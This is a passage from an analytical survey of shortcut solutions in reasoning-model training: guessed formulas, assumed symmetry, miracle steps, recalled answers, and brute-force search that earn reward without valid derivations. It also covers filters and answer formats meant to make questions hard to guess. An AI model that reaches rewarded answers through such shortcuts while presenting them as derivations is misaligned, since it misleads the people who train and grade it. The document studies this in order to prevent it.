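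Solvers also state a general formula and then check it on small cases. One question asked for the greatest length of a tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. A model asserted that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked the formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519. Ren and colleagues found no argument in the solution that a longer tour was impossible.

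In problems about maximum or minimum values, the convenient special case is usually the symmetric one. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the sides of a triangle satisfy 2a² + b² + c² = 4 and the solver must maximise its area. The condition is symmetric in b and c, so o3-mini set them equal and found the correct maximum, √5/5. Its solution included a remark that the assumption could be checked later, but no proof.

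This case has a proof. For a given a, the condition fixes b² + c², and therefore the distance from the vertex opposite side a to that side's midpoint. The triangle's height above side a can't exceed this distance, and equals it only when b = c.

The same habit failed on another question, where a³b + b³c + c³a = 3 and the solver must find the smallest value of

(a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴)⁴ + 1000(a²b² + b²c² + c²a²).

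Setting a = b = c = 1 gives 3,081, which was o3-mini's answer. The true minimum, 2,625, occurs when the three numbers are unequal. Its solution included the false claim that an inequality ruled out anything smaller than 3,081, so a confident statement about a symmetric case doesn't prove the inequality.

### Mistakes that leave the answer unchanged

In other solutions, the model derives the answer incorrectly but still gets the right final answer. This can happen in the digit-sum question because 28 and 19 have the same digit sum. Mang and colleagues describe a similar coincidence in a probability question. The correct probability was 7/22 and the model found 9/20, but the question asked for the sum of numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both.

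Rounding can hide an error in the same way. One of Wang and colleagues' examples reduces to finding the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, which is about 3.847. The model calculated the sum as 3.31758 but still correctly answered 3. In another example, the model had to find the last digit of a tower of powers made of 24 copies of 24. It misread the definition and used four copies, but the last digit is 6 either way.

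A longer solution in Mang and colleagues' collection concerns a point that moves in rounds of three steps: reflection in the x-axis, a shift up by 2, and reflection in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model counted each step as a full round, so it reversed two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because two rounds return any point to its starting position.

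These false positives are hard to spot by skimming because the solution looks complete and its wording doesn't suggest a guess, so a reader has to redo the calculation to find them. They are probably less dangerous in training than the habit of assuming symmetry, because a slip rarely carries over to the next question.

### Producing an answer from memory

A model may also remember the answer from having seen the question or a similar one. Ren and colleagues give the example of a physics question about the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length. The question was designed to make the solver derive the shape from the law of elasticity. The model got stuck on the tension, wrote that it recalled the shape as a parabola, and added "I've seen this." It then gave a two-line justification for that shape.

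Most cases are less explicit. Mang and colleagues use the term "miracle step" for a correct result that appears suddenly after invalid work. In one solution, an incorrect equation led to x = −827, and the next line gave the correct value, x = 73. Wang and colleagues found that Llama answered one AIME question by listing seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, without carrying out any of them. The solution ended with the correct answer, 245.

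Readers can't tell from the text alone whether such an answer came from memory, a guess or a calculation the model did not write down. Researchers can test for recall by making the model answer without written reasoning, and Mang and colleagues' results suggest that memory contributes to these answers.

### Two classifications

Mang and colleagues classified false positives by the flaw in the written solution. They collected 680 solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with outcome rewards, four for each of 170 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a set of error types, and four human annotators then checked the solutions and could propose additional types. The final list has six:

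| Type | Typical example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after confused work, with no justification | 21 |
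| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

The most common type, about a quarter of the total, is also the mildest. A solver who divides by x without addressing whether x could be zero may have derived everything else properly, and many teachers would take off a mark instead of rejecting the solution. A count of false positives therefore depends heavily on how strict the annotators are. Wang and colleagues used broader categories (jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors) and let annotators disregard minor mistakes that did not affect the answer.

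Ren and colleagues instead classified solutions by how the model obtained the answer. They identified five strategies and put everything else in a residual class, which includes solving a simpler problem than the one stated. A panel of language models applied the classification to solutions by 11 models on difficult questions. The figures below are percentages of the shortcuts found in each subject:

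| Strategy | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a formula | 44.0 | 65.5 | 18.8 |
| Guessing an answer | 24.7 | 11.5 | 60.1 |
| Searching numerically | 9.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Guessing a pattern | 8.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Enumerating candidates | 7.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Anything else | 6.7 | 18.7 | 14.5 |

Search and pattern guessing account for about a quarter of the mathematical shortcuts but are rare in the other subjects. Ren and colleagues suggest that these strategies need targets that are easy to check, which are more common in mathematics. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because an earlier version of their automatic judge assigned the same class as a human expert to only 48% of the 67 solutions that both had flagged.

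The two classifications overlap only partly. A formula extended from three cases is an overgeneralization in one and pattern guessing in the other. Errors that cancel don't fit naturally among Ren and colleagues' strategies, because the model was trying to derive the answer. The strategies are more useful to someone writing questions, since they suggest what to change in the question, while the types of flaw are more useful to someone marking solutions.

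### When search is a legitimate method

A list of suspicious techniques is not enough to identify a shortcut, because good solutions also use trial, enumeration and numerical calculation. Ren and colleagues therefore define a "solution hack", their term for a false positive, by the role a technique plays. They begin with the ability that the question tests and the methods that experts would accept as using it, including methods absent from the reference solution. A correct solution is a hack if it replaces that ability with some other method at an essential step and gives no valid derivation that independently establishes the answer. They apply three tests:

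1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the question is supposed to test? Guessing an incidental value along the way does not count.
2. Does it avoid the intended ability, or use that ability in an unexpected way?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Two chemistry solutions identify an unknown metal salt by testing candidates, but only one is acceptable. In that one, the model first used the data to derive an equation linking two unknown masses. It then tried iron, checked every stated condition, and used the equation to exclude the alternatives.

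In the other, the model first recalled thallium sulfate, then checked that its metal content matched the stated 81% by mass. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. Both models tested a candidate, but only the first had narrowed the possibilities beforehand and ruled out the other compounds.

The same tests apply to the digit-sum question when a solver finds n = 19 by trial. Finding n is the essential step, and trial is a reasonable way to solve such a small equation in whole numbers, so only the third test is in doubt. The solution passes that test if the solver notes that (n+1)(n+3) increases with n. Otherwise it has the same gap as the thallium solution.

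Ren and colleagues count the example of the six primes as a hack on all three tests, but the third is doubtful. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes that multiply to the given number must be the right ones. If the model tested the primes and multiplied them correctly, its search did establish the answer. The search would then count as a hack only on the first two tests, which depend on what the question was supposed to assess. In the terms used here, it is a shortcut but arguably not a false positive.

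Recall is sometimes legitimate. A solution may cite a standard theorem, and questions that test factual knowledge are meant to be answered from memory. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their judge on such questions, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions, so they advise against using it for them.

### Is finding the answer a skill in itself?

These distinctions arguably undervalue search. Mathematicians often compute examples, notice a pattern and form a conjecture long before they have a proof. *Conjecturing* (2025) measures this stage separately from the rest of formal mathematical work. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had to produce only the conjecture, they succeeded on fewer than 6% of 457 problems. They often wrote definitions or auxiliary results instead, so the low scores partly reflect trouble with the task's format. Still, the scores don't suggest that conjecturing is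 trivial.

Balepur and colleagues make a similar argument about working from the answer options. Models shown the options without the question sometimes relied on superficial cues, but more often they recalled relevant facts, discarded false statements or tried to work out the question. On a set of school science questions, the reconstructed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly. Inferring a missing question takes knowledge and reasoning, though the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions before.

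Whether such a skill deserves credit depends on what the question is meant to test. Ren and colleagues accept eliminating explicit options as legitimate, and in the quadratic example back-solving shows that 40 is the only option that fits. This is good exam technique, but it is a shortcut if the developer wants to teach the relation between a quadratic's roots and its coefficients. A model that has learned only to test options cannot use that method on open questions. Likewise, a correct conjecture deserves full credit on a task that asks for conjectures, but it is not evidence that the model can prove them.

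This reply is sound, but someone has to decide what each question tests, and contest questions rarely include that information. Two experts could reasonably disagree about whether searching is an acceptable way to answer a question that asks for six primes. When nobody has recorded a question's purpose, the third test is the safest of the three, because whether an argument establishes its conclusion doesn't depend on the question writer's intent.

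## Testing whether a question can be answered by guessing

Developers can find many guessable questions before training, without the careful reading needed to judge whether a solution establishes its answer. One method is to have a model answer each question with no written reasoning and count how often it is right. Developers also search the questions and reference answers for features that make guessing easy, such as an answer that recurs throughout the set.

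### Asking for the answer alone

In an answer-only probe, the model must give its final answer immediately. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an early version. The team had noticed that some hard problems have easily guessed answers. It excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, then prompted a model to guess the answer to each remaining question without reasoning. It removed a question if any of eight guesses was correct, and found that eight attempts were enough to remove most of the easily guessed questions.

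Researchers still use this rule. To assemble mathematics training questions for *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined several public collections and dropped every question that small models solved "without thinking" on at least one of eight tries.

Many recent models have a thinking mode that developers can switch off, but the model may still write a few lines of working before its answer. A correct answer would then show that the question is easy, not that it can be guessed. To prevent such working, a developer can start the model's response with the opening of the answer box and allow only as many tokens as an answer needs. Repeated attempts also need some randomness, because a model that always picks its most probable output gives the same answer every time.

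If one immediate answer is correct with probability g, and the attempts are independent, a question survives n attempts with probability (1 − g)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for 8 and 64 attempts, along with the number of attempts needed to catch 95% of such questions:

| Guess rate | Survives 8 attempts | Survives 64 attempts | Attempts needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | under 0.1% | 11 |
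| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% | 2,995 |

Eight attempts therefore catch most questions that are as guessable as a four-option multiple-choice question, but only a little over half of those with a guess rate of 0.1. The digit-sum question from the 2019 contest has a guess rate of about 1 in 11, so eight attempts would miss it 47% of the time.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions contains 200 with a guess rate of 0.25, 300 with a rate of 0.1 and 500 with a rate of 0.01. The eight-attempt rule keeps about 20, 129 and 461 of them, respectively. It lowers the average guess rate from 8.5% to 3.7% but removes about 390 questions, including 39 with a guess rate of only 0.01. This reduction is useful, but a model will still sometimes guess the answers to many of the remaining questions.

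*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses a similar test to choose solutions worth studying, but allows one lucky answer. It counts the reasoning as necessary if the model fails in at least four of five attempts without it. A question with a guess rate of 0.25 passes that test 63% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1 passes 92% of the time. The rule suits the paper's purpose of finding solutions where the reasoning makes a difference, but it would be a weak filter for training questions.

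### Screening by content

A developer can also remove questions because of what they ask. Reflection Team (2026), in *Beam Model Technical Report*, describes how the American company Reflection AI prepared mathematics and science questions for its open-weight model Beam. Starting from more than a million questions, the team removed several kinds as guessable:

- yes/no and multiple-choice questions
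- questions whose wording gives the reader a short list of candidate answers
- questions that leave only a few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix or a probability with few possible outcomes
- questions whose reference answer is unusually common in the whole pool, such as 0, 1 or π
- questions that a solver can answer by reciting a memorised definition or formula
- questions that accidentally reveal the answer or make it trivial.

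A question can be guessable even if it offers no options. For example, the rank of a 3 × 3 matrix is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and it is 0 only if every entry is zero. A solver who sees a nonzero entry can narrow the answer to three candidates without calculating anything.

The team removed such questions because a model can learn to guess within its written reasoning instead of deriving the answer. Longer reasoning then helps it little, and its behaviour degenerates into what the team calls a "guess-based policy". For example, a model could learn to answer 1 out of habit because that guess is sometimes right.

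Solving another problem can easily reintroduce guessable questions. To make use of online forum posts, the Reflection Team had a model turn requests for derivations into questions with short answers that a judge could check. In the team's example, a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk became a question asking for the value. That value, ½MR², is in most introductory mechanics textbooks, so a model can recite it. Unless a later filter removed the new question, training on it rewarded the recall that the team wanted to exclude.

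The answer-only probe and this list would both miss some shortcuts. In the contest question about the 2025th term of a sequence, o3-mini calculated three terms and extended the pattern to get 248. Few models would guess 248 outright, and it is not a particularly common answer, but a model can find it this way in only a few lines.

Some of the Reflection Team's other checks could catch such cases. Before reinforcement learning began, it removed questions that the model often solved with a small reasoning budget, though its stated aim was to avoid wasting computing time on easy questions. It also had a model write new university-level questions, solve each one, and revise any that had a solution of one or two lines. For expert-level questions, separate solvers looked for unintended shortcuts.

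### The score of a solver that always gives the same answer

To see how much a solver could gain from common answers, a developer can count the reference answers. If n(a) of the N questions have the answer a, a solver that always gives the commonest answer scores

B = max n(a) / N.

Equivalent answers need the same form before the count, so that 1/2 and 0.5 do not look like different answers.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, calculated the scores from guessing common answers to the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The most common answer is 2, and a solver that always gives it scores 2.69%. They also report a figure of 20.6% for the ten most common answers, which must be the share of questions whose answer is among the ten. They describe it as the score from picking one of the ten at random, but that score would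 be only about 2%, because it is the average of the ten individual shares, none of which exceeds 2.69%. If their figure for the hundred most common answers is also a share of questions, those answers cover about half of the questions.

The eight most common answers must cover at least eight tenths of what the ten most common cover, or about 16.5% of the MATH training set. The eight-attempt rule would therefore remove at least that share of the questions if the attempts came from a program that listed those eight answers without reading the questions.

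The score of 2.69% understates how often a solver can guess correctly after glancing at the question. About 24% of the MATH answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10. A solver who knows only that the answer is in this range and picks at random is right one time in 21, or 4.8% of the time. A solver who always answers 2 is right about 11% of the time, because 2 is the answer to roughly 200 of the 1,806 questions in this group. Counting the possible answers therefore gives a poor estimate of the guess rate when some answers are much more common than others.

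It is better to find the most common answer for each type of question than for the whole set. *MathVista* (2023), a test of mathematical reasoning about images, included a "frequent guess" baseline of this kind. Suppose a set has 80 counting questions, 70 probability questions and 50 others. The most common answer overall is 2, which is correct for 12 counting questions and 4 of the others, so always answering 2 scores 16 out of 200, or 8%. The most common answer by type is 2 for the counting questions, 1/2 for the probability questions (14 cases) and 1 for the others (5 cases), so guessing by type scores 12 + 14 + 5 = 31 out of 200, or 15.5%.

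With enough types, each would contain a single question and this calculation would give the solver a score of 100%. A fairer method is to find the most common answers in one part of the set and score them on another. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of a language model tuned for longevity research, reports scores from both methods. On one task, guessing the most common label scored 27.0% when the label came from the same questions and 25.5% when it came from separate ones. On another task, with very uneven labels, the score was 82.3% either way.

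A high score means the pool needs changes, but the developer doesn't necessarily have to remove every question with a common answer. If training contains no question with the answer 0, the model is never rewarded for giving it, even though 0 is sometimes correct. The developer can avoid this by limiting how many questions share an answer or by changing what some of the questions ask for.

### What a correct immediate answer means

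A model can succeed in an answer-only probe because the answer is easy to guess, because the model has memorized it, or because the model can do the calculation without writing it down. Mang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for "miracle steps", solutions in which a correct result suddenly follows invalid work.

They made their 4-billion-parameter model give only a final answer, and collected 64 candidate answers using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each step. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. It was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other types of false positive.

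Mang and colleagues concluded that the model had probably memorised many of the answers during its early training. They argued that the problems were unlikely to be simple, because even with written reasoning the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones at the first attempt. Guessing also seemed unlikely because there were many possible answers. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, and answers in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad questions, include formulas, intervals and functions.

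They also doubted that the model had used rules of thumb to narrow down the possible answers. Its candidate answers differed from problem to problem instead of clustering around small integers, and the model did about as well on OlympiadBench as on sets with simpler answers.

The case against blind guessing is strong for AIME. Its answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses include the correct one 6.4% of the time, well below the 33% that the model reached on its worst test set. The case is weaker for MATH, the source of another of the four test sets. If the hundred most common answers in the MATH training set cover about half of its questions, the 64 most common cover at least about 32%, so 64 guesses could get many MATH questions right without a derivation.

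Informed guessing is harder to rule out, and the candidate answers that Mang and colleagues publish for three AIME questions look much like informed guesses. One question requires counting the starting numbers up to 2,024 from which a particular player can win a game. The candidates include 1,012, 675, 506 and 404, which are about a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2,024. The correct answer, 809, is about two fifths.

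Another question concerns a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13. All but one of the published candidates are multiples of 13, and so is the answer, 468. Only 77 integers from 0 to 999 are multiples of 13, so a model that tried such numbers could easily find the answer within 64 attempts without remembering it. A model that remembered the answer would also probably put it first, but the correct answer is not first in any of the three published lists. These lists are samples, however, and may not follow the model's ranking.

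The comparison with OlympiadBench is also inconclusive, because a solver would seriously consider only a few of the infinitely many possible formulas for a given question. The sample answers include 2, 2n − 2 and f(x) = 1/x, all of which a guesser might try.

The higher figure for miracle steps could reflect guessing or memorisation, since either can make a result appear suddenly in a solution. The classification of false positives contained only 21 solutions with miracle steps, and if the probe used the problems from those solutions, the gap between 83% and 63% amounts to about four cases. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for memorisation is a correlation and that guessing and rules of thumb may contribute.

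Changing the numbers in a question would be a more direct test. If 399 replaces 440 in the digit-sum question, the equation becomes (n+1)(n+3) = 399, so n = 18 and the answer changes from 10 to 9. A model that still answers 10 is probably repeating a memorized answer. If it answers 9, it may have done the calculation internally, although one correct answer could still be luck. Correct answers to several versions, each with a different answer, would make luck less likely. Testing the model on questions published after its training data ends also helps check for memorization.

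The Reflection Team also looked for signs of memory when it prepared questions for web search. If a model could answer a question without searching, the team took this as a sign that it remembered the answer and dropped the question. That inference is safer for obscure facts, which a model can't work out from the question, than for mathematics.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the model has memorised the question, changing the numbers may fix it. If the answer is still a small integer or an obvious fraction of a number in the question, new numbers won't help, and the developer has to ask for something else. If the model can do the calculation without writing out the steps, the question may be sound but easy.

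### What the filter costs

The eight-attempt rule also removes sound questions. A model that has learned arithmetic well can give the product of two small numbers immediately, and the rule counts this as a guess. Easy questions are more likely to have guessable answers. Wang, Basu and colleagues found that 69.2% of the easiest MATH questions had answers of a type with few possible values, compared with 45.9% of the hardest. A filter based on the form of the answer would therefore remove a larger share of easy questions than of hard ones, and a weak model may need those easy questions at the start of training.

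Losing a question that the model always solves does little harm. Muennighoff and colleagues anyway remove questions that weak models always solve, along with those that strong models never solve. It is more serious to lose questions that a model sometimes answers immediately but solves much more often by reasoning.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 30% of the time without written reasoning and 90% of the time with it. For a second question, the figures are 20% and 22%. The eight-attempt rule removes the first question with probability 94% and the second with probability 83%, so it is more likely to discard the question on which reasoning helps more.

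A fairer test compares the two success rates. Let P be the success rate with reasoning and g the rate for immediate answers. If sound attempts always succeed and unsound ones succeed as often as immediate answers do, the share of sound attempts is

s = (P − g) / (1 − g).

This gives 86% for the first question and 2.5% for the second. False positives then make up about 5% of the correct answers to the first question and 89% of those to the second. These false-positive shares may be too low, because an unsound attempt that extends a pattern or searches for a value can succeed more often than an immediate answer does.

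Wang, Basu and colleagues apply the same correction to multiple-choice tests, setting g to the success rate of random choice. They estimate that guesses make up 53.4% of an untrained half-billion-parameter model's correct answers on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options. Developers can run more specific tests on multiple-choice questions, for example by showing the model the options without the question.

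Comparing success rates reliably takes more than eight attempts, but immediate answers are short. If each answer takes ten tokens, 64 attempts produce 640 tokens, often fewer than a single rollout with full reasoning.

All of these figures depend on which model is tested. A small model has memorized fewer questions and can do less calculation internally, so its correct answers are more likely to be guesses, but it will also miss answers that a larger model can recall or narrow down. The most relevant model to test is therefore the one the developer intends to train, perhaps together with a smaller one to help explain the correct answers. The result can still go out of date, because training can raise the guess rate. Repeating the probe on saved versions of the model would reveal questions that have become guessable during training.

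## Choosing an answer format that is hard to guess

A developer who finds a guessable question can often keep the mathematics and change what the question asks for. However, the answer formats that are easiest to check tend to be easy to guess. A checker compares two small integers almost without error, but a faulty attempt often ends in the right small integer by accident. This rarely happens with exact expressions, though a checker may reject a correct expression written in an unfamiliar way. Several widely used training sets allow lucky matches in order to avoid such checking errors.

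### Turning expressions into integers

*DAPO* (2025), the open recipe that Wen and colleagues used in their experiments, came with DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 questions. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University collected questions from the web and competition sites. The original answers included formulas and other expressions that were hard to parse with fixed rules, so the team followed the AIME and selected or converted questions to make every answer an integer. If an answer had the form (a+√b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c.

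Suppose the original question asks for the positive root of x² − x − 1 = 0. The answer is (1+√5)/2, so the rewritten question has the answer 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. But 21 ordered triples of positive integers add up to 8. In nine of them b, the number under the root, is 1 or 4, so the square root is a whole number. The other 12 give 12 different irrational numbers, and 11 of those are wrong. One wrong value is (2+√3)/3, which is about 1.24, while the correct value is about 1.62.

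Suppose that unsound attempts pick a and c at random from 1 to 5 and b from 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10. Only one of the 150 possible expressions (0.7%) is correct, but 12 of them (8%) have numbers that add up to the correct sum, 8. If the model derives the answer in 5% of its rollouts, converting the answer to a sum raises the share of false positives among rewarded rollouts from 11% to 60%.

Adding the numerator and denominator of a fraction causes the same problem. In the probability question where a model found 9/20 instead of 7/22, both fractions gave 29. Twelve other probabilities in lowest terms also give 29.

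The rewritten question must also state the form of the answer, because a, b and c are otherwise undefined. It needs a condition such as "b has no square factor above 1", since (2+√20)/4 equals (1+√5)/2 but gives 26 instead of 8. The solver learns from the stated form that the answer contains a single square root. A solver who has found 1.618 by trial could check the 150 expressions and would find only one within 0.005 of it.

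Asking for 10,000a + 100b + c instead still gives an integer and avoids the collisions, because no two triples of positive integers below 100 give the same result. The correct expression gives 10,502, and (2+√3)/3 gives 20,303. This version still reveals the form of the answer. Asking for the whole-number part of a million times the root, 1,618,033, would not reveal it, but a solver could then earn the reward with a numerical search alone.

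The recipe still worked with the converted answers. Training raised the AIME 2024 accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from near zero to 50%, compared with 30% for a basic GRPO run. The two runs differed in training algorithm, not answer format, so the comparison does not show how much the conversion reduced accuracy.

### Training sets with only integer answers

Researchers still train on such sets. In *ReDiPPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined DAPO-Math-17K with 40,188 integer-answer questions from DeepMath-103K, about 39% of that collection. They chose integer answers because a rule-based checker can compare them reliably.

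Selecting questions that already have integer answers is safer than converting other answers to integers, because conversion can turn different expressions into the same integer. However, this selection favours counting questions, many of which have small answers.

*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025), a test of small models, includes only questions with integer answers because other formats led to checking errors. When the reference answer was "5 or 13", some checkers read only the first or last box in the response and ignored the other value. When it was "3,4,5", some rejected "5,3,4" even though the order did not matter.

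They then looked for questions that at least one of these models never answered correctly in 1,024 attempts, and found 181. This step also removes most guessable questions. If an attempt has a 1% chance of matching the reference by luck, the chance that all 1,024 attempts miss is only about 3 in 100,000. An integer answer can therefore be hard to guess, but the developer has to test whether it is.

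*DAPO*'s description of the conversion sets no minimum size for the integers, and simple expressions produce small ones. In the example with 150 expressions, every sum lies between 4 and 20, and 69% lie between 8 and 14. A solver who always answered 11 would be right 11% of the time.

### A wider range of integers

AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. Contest writers can fit a much larger number into this range by asking for its remainder when divided by 1,000, as in the question about the 2025th term of a sequence. If wrong values are spread evenly over the remainders, about one in a thousand will match the correct remainder, far fewer than if the question asked for a digit sum.

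The range helps only if the answers are spread across it. A count that is obviously below 20 is easy to guess even when the rules allow answers up to 999. A large remainder can also still be guessed from a pattern in small cases, as o3-mini's answer to the sequence question shows.

Accepting answers within a tolerance makes them easier to guess. Ren and colleagues accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference. If the reference is 200, this admits all 19 integers from 191 to 209. That tolerance may suit a physical measurement, but in mathematics it would undo much of the benefit of using a large integer as the answer.

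### Exact expressions and formulas

The developer can also leave (1+√5)/2 as it is and use a better checker. This prevents collisions and avoids hinting at the answer's form. However, the checker will reject more correct answers, because an expression can be written in many more equivalent forms than an integer.

A formula with a variable in it gives more protection against numerical search. Suppose the question asks for the positive root of x² − px − 1 = 0 in terms of p. The answer is

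(p + √(p² + 4))/2,

and the value 1.618 covers only the case p = 1. The checker can evaluate the model's formula and the reference formula at several random values of p, so it doesn't have to recognise every way of writing the same formula. The wrong formula (1 + √(p² + 4))/2 gives the correct value at p = 1, but at p = 3 it gives about 2.30 instead of 3.30.

Even so, a solver may remember the formula or fit one to a few cases, which is a common shortcut in mathematics.

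### Asking for several values

A question can require several values and reward only an answer that gets all of them right. In the example with 150 expressions, only one triple gives the correct answer if the question asks for a, b and c separately, but 12 do if it asks for their sum. If a solver guesses two values independently with success rates g₁ and g₂, the chance of guessing both is g₁·g₂. For example, if each rate is 10%, the chance of guessing both is 1%.

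This gain disappears when one value determines the other. Asking for both n and its digit sum is no harder than asking for n, because anyone who has n can add up its digits. The values should come from separate steps of the derivation.

Asking for the solutions is also better than asking how many there are. The contest question about ordered pairs of positive numbers has the answer 1 because it asks for a count. If it asked for the pairs themselves, a guess of 1 would earn no reward, though a solver who found the only pair by trial and error would still be rewarded.

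Asking for several values also makes sound attempts less reliable. If a model with a valid derivation reports each of three values correctly 95% of the time, and its slips are independent, it reports all three correctly 86% of the time. The question should specify the order of the values and require all of them in a single box, to avoid the checking errors that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found.

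### Large and structured answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of difficult research-level problems run by the research group Epoch AI, takes the idea of a large answer space further. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the documentation for the set's hardest part, explains that a model submits a short Python function that returns the answer. The answer is often an integer or an object from SymPy, a computer-algebra library, so a program can check quite elaborate answers.

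The designers also wanted the problems to be "guessproof". *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) reports that 14 mathematicians read 29 attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini-high, 13 of which reached the correct answer. In a substantial minority of those 13, the model had skipped part of the intended reasoning, which the researchers call "cheesing". In one case, it calculated the answer from a correct conjecture of its own that it never tried to prove. The sample is small, but it shows that a model can skip part of a derivation even when a blind guess would almost certainly fail.

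Problem writers also applied the rule unevenly. One contributor, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, wrote that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". This contributor had treated the rule as a critical constraint, but noted that the mathematician Daniel Litt said he had not fully internalised it.

The post describes another drawback of numerical answers. Its author had helped choose problems for contests that used them, and found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative problems. The format can therefore favour problems whose difficulty lies in calculation. The author suspected that this helped explain why o3-mini did well on FrontierMath but poorly on proof problems, although OpenAI's high scores also came from much longer reasoning than ordinary users could obtain.

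Keeping the answer key correct has taken considerable work. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Its announcement doesn't attribute these errors to the answer format. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, however, an earlier correction did involve a faulty grader, for one problem that five versions of OpenAI's models had in fact solved.

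A large answer space also does little to stop a model from looking up a result. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that saved it much of the work. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, ChatGPT Agent was the only model compared that had web search, and it solved 14 problems that no other model solved. The set contains no pure look-up problems, so using the literature may have been legitimate in some of these solutions. Still, the difficulty of such a problem depends on which sources the model can consult.

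A model can also find an answer by searching for it. In Ren and colleagues' example of the six consecutive primes, there are far too many possible answers to guess, but the model searched a range containing only 35 odd numbers. Search can work if a question's conditions narrow down the candidates and make each one easy to test, however many digits the answer has.

### Choosing the correct proofs

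Some mathematical results are proofs, so they have no final value to check. In *Proof2Hybrid*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) turned such results into questions that a program can mark. They saw problems with the usual formats. A true/false question about a proof gives a guesser a 50% chance, and models differ in how much imprecision they accept in a correct proof. In a multiple-choice question, a model may compare the options and pick one for non-mathematical reasons.

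Their format presents n statements with proofs and requires the model to identify the m correct ones. They used m = 2 and n = 6, which gives 6·5/2 = 15 possible pairs, so a random choice succeeds one time in 15. The six items come from different theorems or definitions, so the model cannot compare two versions of the same proof. The model is also told that exactly two are correct, so it can rank the items without deciding how strict to be.

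Partial knowledge raises the odds of a correct guess considerably. Ruling out two faulty items leaves four items and six possible pairs, and ruling out three leaves only three pairs. Even without such knowledge, a group of 16 random guesses includes a correct one 67% of the time, compared with 1.6% for 16 uniformly random guesses at an AIME answer. The format is therefore much better than true/false but still quite guessable for a training set.

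Most of the effort goes into making convincing errors. For a test on algebraic geometry, Peng and colleagues took definitions and proofs from the Stacks project, an open reference work, and had five models introduce mistakes. Four models then judged each altered version three times. The researchers kept a version if it was judged wrong in 7 to 10 of the 12 verdicts. A higher count suggested that the mistake was too obvious, and a lower count suggested that it might not be a mistake.

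This process needs no human authors, but it relies on models to check whether the altered mathematics is wrong. If they mistake a valid variation for an error, the reference answer is incorrect. The questions also test the ability to find faults in proofs, which is a different skill from writing them.

### Making brute force fail

Changing a question's conditions can make a shortcut harder without changing the answer format. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote two new versions of each. The original method solves the simple version but not the hard one, although the hard one's wording stays close to the original. Both versions have new answers, so repeating a memorised answer would fail.

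One of their techniques was to replace a key number with a much larger one, so that a solver could no longer try every case. They also barred models from running code, because a short search program can solve many of the problems. Developers who train models with a code interpreter need larger numbers than those who train without one.

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, and the task is to find the probability that three chosen at random are in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen as first, second and third presenters, and the task is to find the probability that the second sits next to both of the others. There are 10·9·8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten, and the two neighbours can speak in either order, so 20 choices work and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still gave the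 original answer, 1/12.

A program could easily list all 720 choices. With N people the probability is

2N / [N(N − 1)(N − 2)] = 2 / [(N − 1)(N − 2)],

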